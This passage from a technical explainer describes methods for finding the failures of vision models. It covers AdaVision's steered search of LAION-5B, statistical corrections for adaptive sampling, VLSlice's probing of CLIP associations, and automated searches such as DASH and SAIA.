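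Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance in large samples than a Rogan–Gladen correction, which is another reason to prefer it when both are possible. Their proof concerns uncertain outcomes, so the result may not hold for uncertain concepts. However, in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the Rogan–Gladen correction remained accurate when the labelled sample and the test data had different shares of positive cases, while the study's newer calibration method was off by up to 14 points. An investigator who has human labels only for an older dataset may therefore have to use a correction based on recall and rejection rates.

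The investigator must also produce the machine labels without using the human labels. If the investigator tries ten wordings of a query and keeps the one that agrees best with the labelled sample, CLIP will look more accurate on that sample than it is elsewhere, and the interval will be too narrow. The investigator can avoid this by choosing the wording on one set of labelled images and calculating the correction on another.

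## Steering the search towards failures

A plain text query returns the images that best match it, and a strong model may classify nearly all of them correctly. An investigator can often find failures faster by using the first few failures to guide the next search. Most test sets are too small for this. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a model with 90% accuracy gets about five wrong per class. The interactive tool AdaVision therefore searches LAION-5B, which has more than five billion web images.

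### How AdaVision works

In the tool that Gao and colleagues built, a person and a retrieval model take turns:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves the closest images.
2. The model under test processes these images. The user marks a few of its outputs as pass or fail, and marks images that don't fit the topic as off-topic.
3. The tool mixes the embeddings of up to three on-topic images, preferably failures, with the embedding of the topic's text. It then searches again with the result.
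4. Two small classifiers, trained on the user's labels so far, sort the new images. Likely failures come first and likely off-topic images last.
5. The user labels some of the new images, renames the topic if the failures have something more specific in common, and returns to step 3.
6. When a topic has no more to offer, GPT-3 suggests others. Its prompts ask, for example, for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, and include topics that have already produced many failures.

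For step 3, the tool draws the images at random but favours confident mistakes. If the model is 90% confident, a wrong answer gives the image a weight of 1.9 in the draw and a right answer gives it 0.1. The tool then averages the chosen embeddings, again with random weights. Let $v_f$ be this average, $t$ the text embedding, $\theta$ the angle between them and $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. The new query is

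$$q=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v_f+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,t$$

This is spherical interpolation. The query is the average of the images at $\lambda=0$ and the text at $\lambda=1$, and it moves along the arc between them as $\lambda$ increases.

The images have more influence on the ranking than the formula suggests, because CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (2025) reports that correct matches scored between 0.7 and 1 for an image query but only between 0.25 and 0.38 for a text query. Suppose photograph A scores 0.80 against the failures and 0.22 against the text, while B scores 0.65 and 0.28. If $\theta$ is about 75 degrees, B ranks first only when $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.74, so about three quarters of the random queries favour A, the photograph that more closely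 resembles the failures. This helps the search find more failures but can also lead it off topic, which is one reason the tool needs off-topic labels.

The classifiers receive embeddings of both the image and the model's answer, so they can learn, for example, that the answer "microwave" is usually wrong for a particular topic. The tool retrains them after every round because training takes less than a second.

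### What people found with it

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, on bananas or brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles or stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes from kitchens or schools. Each person did one 15-to-20-minute round with the full tool and another of the same length with plain text search.

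Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with plain search. A topic counted as a bug once it had produced 8 or 10 failures, depending on the task. Of the 40 participants, 28 found at least one bug with AdaVision and 16 did with plain search. Twelve found two or more with AdaVision, and one did with plain search.

The plain version lacked the mixed queries, the classifiers and GPT-3's suggestions, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A smaller experiment tested the mixed queries separately. For 12 broad topics, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images from each type of search. Once the mixed queries included a few failures, they turned up further failures much faster than text alone did.

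Many of the bugs were easy to describe once someone had seen them. ViT-H/14 tended to label bananas on a kitchen countertop as "microwave", even with no microwave in the picture, and witches on brooms as "cauldron". Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow. The captioning model misidentified oven mitts, which could mislead a blind person relying on its captions.

### Why these images cannot give an error rate

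Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 photographs of bananas on countertops, a true error rate of 10%. A user first labels 20 photographs and finds 2 failures. The tool then retrieves 30 that resemble those two, and 15 of them are failures. The user has now seen 17 failures in 50 photographs, or 34%. This figure mostly measures how well the search worked, and more rounds can move it further from the true error rate because the tool keeps choosing images that resemble failures.

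Researchers can correct for adaptive selection if they know how likely each image was to be chosen. *Active Testing* (2021) does this for test sets in which labels are expensive. Suppose the pool contains $N$ images and the budget allows $M$ labels. Let $e_m$ be 1 if the model is wrong on the $m$-th chosen image and 0 otherwise, and let $r_m$ be how many times as likely the method was to choose that image as a random draw from the unlabelled images would have been. The estimated error rate is

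$$\hat E=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}V_m\,e_m,\qquad V_m=1+\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

If every remaining image is equally likely to be chosen, each weight $V_m$ is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary average. With 1,000 images and 50 labels, a first image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection gets a weight of about 0.14. If it was a fifth as likely, it gets a weight of 4.8. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the average is biased without the weights.

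AdaVision can't use this correction. It returns only the images nearest to each query, so most of the pool can't be selected, and nobody knows how likely a user is to label a given image. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making a small share of the choices at random, so that every remaining image can be selected. It also uses machine labels to reduce the noise, much as prediction-powered inference does. This works for an ordinary test set, but a random draw from five billion web images would almost never show a banana on a countertop. For a pool of that size, it is more practical to use the steered search only to find the concept and then measure the error rate on other images.

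### Measuring the failures again on new images

Gao and colleagues took this approach when they compared AdaVision with Domino. Both methods proposed five topics for each of six ImageNet classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. For each topic, the researchers searched LAION-5B again using only the topic's name. They skipped images that didn't fit or that AdaVision's users had already seen, and labelled the first 50 that remained.

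| Images | Error rate of ViT-H/14 | Error rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic query, "a photo of a [class]" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation images | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino, captions from templates | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, captions from a captioning model | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

The AdaVision topics came from sessions with ViT-H/14 but were also difficult for ResNet-50. The averages are fairly precise because they cover 30 topics with 50 images each, although the rate for a single topic has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

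The comparison puts Domino at a disadvantage in two ways. Domino had only 50 validation images per class, which it divided into 25 candidate clusters, an average of two images each, while AdaVision's users had 20 minutes to search billions of images. Domino's descriptions were also generated automatically, and the table leaves out the many that were nonsensical or didn't mention the class (62% for one version and 33% for the other). In the study by Johnson and colleagues, where people described Domino's clusters themselves, 73% of the hypotheses were correct, so poor captions may explain much of Domino's low score here. One caption described a woman sitting on a chair with a broom, which is a coherent group, but the model failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

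The two baseline error rates, 1.33% for LAION-5B and 11.47% for ImageNet, aren't directly comparable because they use different definitions of an error. ImageNet gives each image one label, so an answer of "plate" for a banana on a plate is wrong. In the LAION-5B rows, an answer counts as an error only if it names something that isn't in the picture. This stricter definition would lower ImageNet's figure too, by an unknown amount. The images at the top of a CLIP ranking are probably easier than ImageNet's, because CLIP tends to favour typical views, but the roughly ninefold gap reflects both the ranking and the definition. Checking the ImageNet errors against the stricter definition would separate the two effects, and would take a few minutes for six classes.

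This affects how Domino compares with the baselines. Gao and colleagues describe its error rates as close to the baselines, and for ViT-H/14 they are below ImageNet's. But they are five to six times as high as those for the generic query, which uses the same definition. Domino did find harder images, though far fewer than AdaVision did.

### Retraining on the failures

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each of the 30 AdaVision topics, 600 in all. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images from generic queries for the same six classes.

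| Test images | Accuracy before | After generic images | After AdaVision images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics, from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New images of the 30 topics, from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other difficult topics in the six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Variants of ImageNet, same six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

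About half of the gain on the discovered topics came from showing the model more web images of these classes, and the rest came from the choice of images. The model also improved on difficult topics that were not in the training images, such as lemon on a waffle, so its improvement was not limited to the 30 topics.

A repair like this could create a new shortcut. If the model learns to answer "banana" for every kitchen countertop, it will start to miss microwaves. The researchers checked 19 related topics, including microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons, and accuracy on them did not fall. This is good evidence that the repair worked, but it covers only one round of fine-tuning, six classes and a very large model. Smaller models may lose more of their earlier accuracy.

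### VLSlice: when CLIP itself is under test

In *VLSlice*, Slyman, Kahng and Lee turned the search on the retrieval model. Their 2023 tool helps users find groups of images that CLIP associates more or less strongly with a word. The user enters a baseline caption, such as "a photo of a person", and another caption, such as "a photo of a CEO". CLIP selects the images that best fit the baseline, 3,000 in the study. Each image $x$ then gets the score

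$$\Delta C(x)=P_{\text{CEO}}(x)-P_{\text{person}}(x)$$

where each $P$ is the image's percentile in the ranking for that caption, as a number from 0 to 1. An image at the 30th percentile for "person" and the 80th for "CEO" scores +0.50. The subtraction keeps clear, typical pictures of people from ranking high for "CEO" just because they fit "person" so well.

The tool clusters the images, mostly by appearance, and the user collects clusters into a slice. It can also show similar-looking clusters whose scores have the opposite sign. For example, one user who had gathered people with glasses found that the men had a positive score but a similar-looking cluster of women with glasses had a negative one. Without the second cluster, the user might have concluded that CLIP associates glasses with CEOs.

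In a study with 22 people, half used VLSlice and half used a plain list of images sorted by $\Delta C$. VLSlice users collected more images on average, both for the CEO task (141 against 107) and for a similar task about "nice" houses (211 against 87). Their slices were also more coherent, but they did not find significantly more of them.

A high $\Delta C$ is not in itself an error, since a photograph rarely shows whether someone is a CEO. It can also arise without any association. If the two rankings were unrelated, a group at the 30th percentile for "person" would average about the 50th for "CEO", giving a $\Delta C$ of +0.20. A user should therefore test the same slice with a few unrelated captions before treating the result as a bias.

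A deeper problem is that CLIP selects the images used to evaluate it. If it fails to recognise some people as people, they will be missing from the 3,000 images, and no slice will show how it treats them. Slyman and colleagues give the example of a search for healthy meals. A model trained on web captions may have learned Western ideas of "meal" and "healthy", so the search would leave out many of the meals that it gets wrong. They conclude that a bias found with VLSlice is probably real, but that finding none is no evidence that the model is unbiased.

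The same reasoning applies to any search in which the retrieval model and the model under test are the same or closely related. The search misses blind spots that the two models share, and any confusions they share can make failures look more common than they are. An investigator can reduce both problems by choosing a retrieval model with a different design and training data, or by starting from human labels.

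### Image pools after LAION-5B

AdaVision's image pool, LAION-5B, is no longer available in its original form. On December 19, 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION, the non-profit organisation behind it, took it down. On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links to images and their captions (LAION, 2024). Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to conditions to get access.

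In January 2023, LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) offered both a public search page and an index that users could download and run themselves. It is unclear whether the public service still works. Ecosyste.ms's May 2025 copy of the search software's instructions still gives the service's address, but the developers had last updated the code in April 2024. An investigator should therefore plan to run the search locally.

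This is practical for a smaller pool. According to the same instructions, one consumer graphics card can embed 100 million images and their captions in about 20 hours. At that rate, embedding all of Re-LAION-5B would take more than six weeks, not counting image downloads. ClickHouse's *LAION 5B dataset* offers 100 million ready-made CLIP embeddings from the original collection. LAION urges anyone still using data from the original to remove the entries that are missing from the new version.

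A company's own unlabelled images may be a better pool to search than either. LAION-5B has few medical or satellite images, and CLIP is weaker on them. Even for everyday subjects, a failure found on web photographs may be rare with the cameras and places that matter to the company. Web links also stop working, so a team that repeats the search later may get different images.

### Searches without a person in the loop

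*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) builds on AdaVision's approach by automatically searching Re-LAION-5B for pictures in which a multimodal model reports an object that isn't there. For each object, a language model writes 50 queries that describe scenes that might suggest it but don't name it. The program retrieves 20 images per query and keeps those in which the model under test reports the object but an object detector doesn't find it. It then retrieves 50 similar images for each one it kept, to check whether the mistake is systematic, and clusters the results.

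A second version replaces the text queries with generated images, adjusting each one until the model under test outputs "yes" while the detector still outputs "no". For one model, PaliGemma, this raised the number of real images found from about 99,000 to 222,000. It also found mistakes that a language model would be unlikely to suggest, such as PaliGemma mistaking beads for a leopard.

The detector replaces the user's labels, so its mistakes matter. The researchers checked ten images for each of 380 objects and found that the detector had missed the object in 5.2% of them, while another 7.8% were ambiguous. This is better than POPE, a popular benchmark for the same kind of model error, where 25.5% of the 137 images on which PaliGemma seemed to invent an object did contain it.

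The size of the image pool also mattered. Searching two standard datasets, one of which has 1.7 million images, would have missed one of PaliGemma's errors. The model wrongly detected a sausage in photographs of baobab trees, but not in the most similar photographs from those datasets.

Augustin and colleagues also tested two models that differed only in their image encoder. When the object was absent, the version with CLIP wrongly answered "yes" 60% of the time and the version with SigLIP 43% of the time. The search itself used a CLIP model, so it may have favoured images that CLIP handles badly. But the CLIP version also answered "yes" more often when the object was present (83% against 77%), so part of the difference may be a general tendency to answer "yes". The search kept only images that another model had already got wrong, so the 60% and 43% are not error rates for ordinary photographs.

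Agents can now also choose the experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces SAIA, a language model with tools to retrieve a classifier's highest-scoring images, generate new images and edit existing ones. SAIA proposes a feature that the classifier might rely on, then compares the classifier's scores on newly generated images with and without that feature. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises its hypothesis and tries again. SAIA found that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

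The researchers tested SAIA on models they had built to depend on known features. When a model depended on two features together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in 80% of cases. When either feature was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also did worse when the dependency went against common stereotypes, so the agent's expectations can limit the search much as a person's can. Its results on generated images still need to be confirmed on real ones.

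Work from 2026 trains or directs the searching model more closely. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that asks increasingly difficult questions about the images in a given dataset. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) has a larger model look for the failures of a smaller one, and chooses each image source $s$ with probability

$$p_s\propto\frac{0.35}{|S|}+0.65\,\hat r_s$$

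where $|S|$ is the number of sources and $\hat r_s$ is the failure rate seen so far in source $s$. With five sources, one with a 40% failure rate is nearly five times as likely to be chosen as one with no failures yet, but the search never abandons a source completely. Because these probabilities are known and never zero, an investigator could weight the results to correct for the choice of source. The weights would not correct for a questioner that picks the hardest questions about each image.
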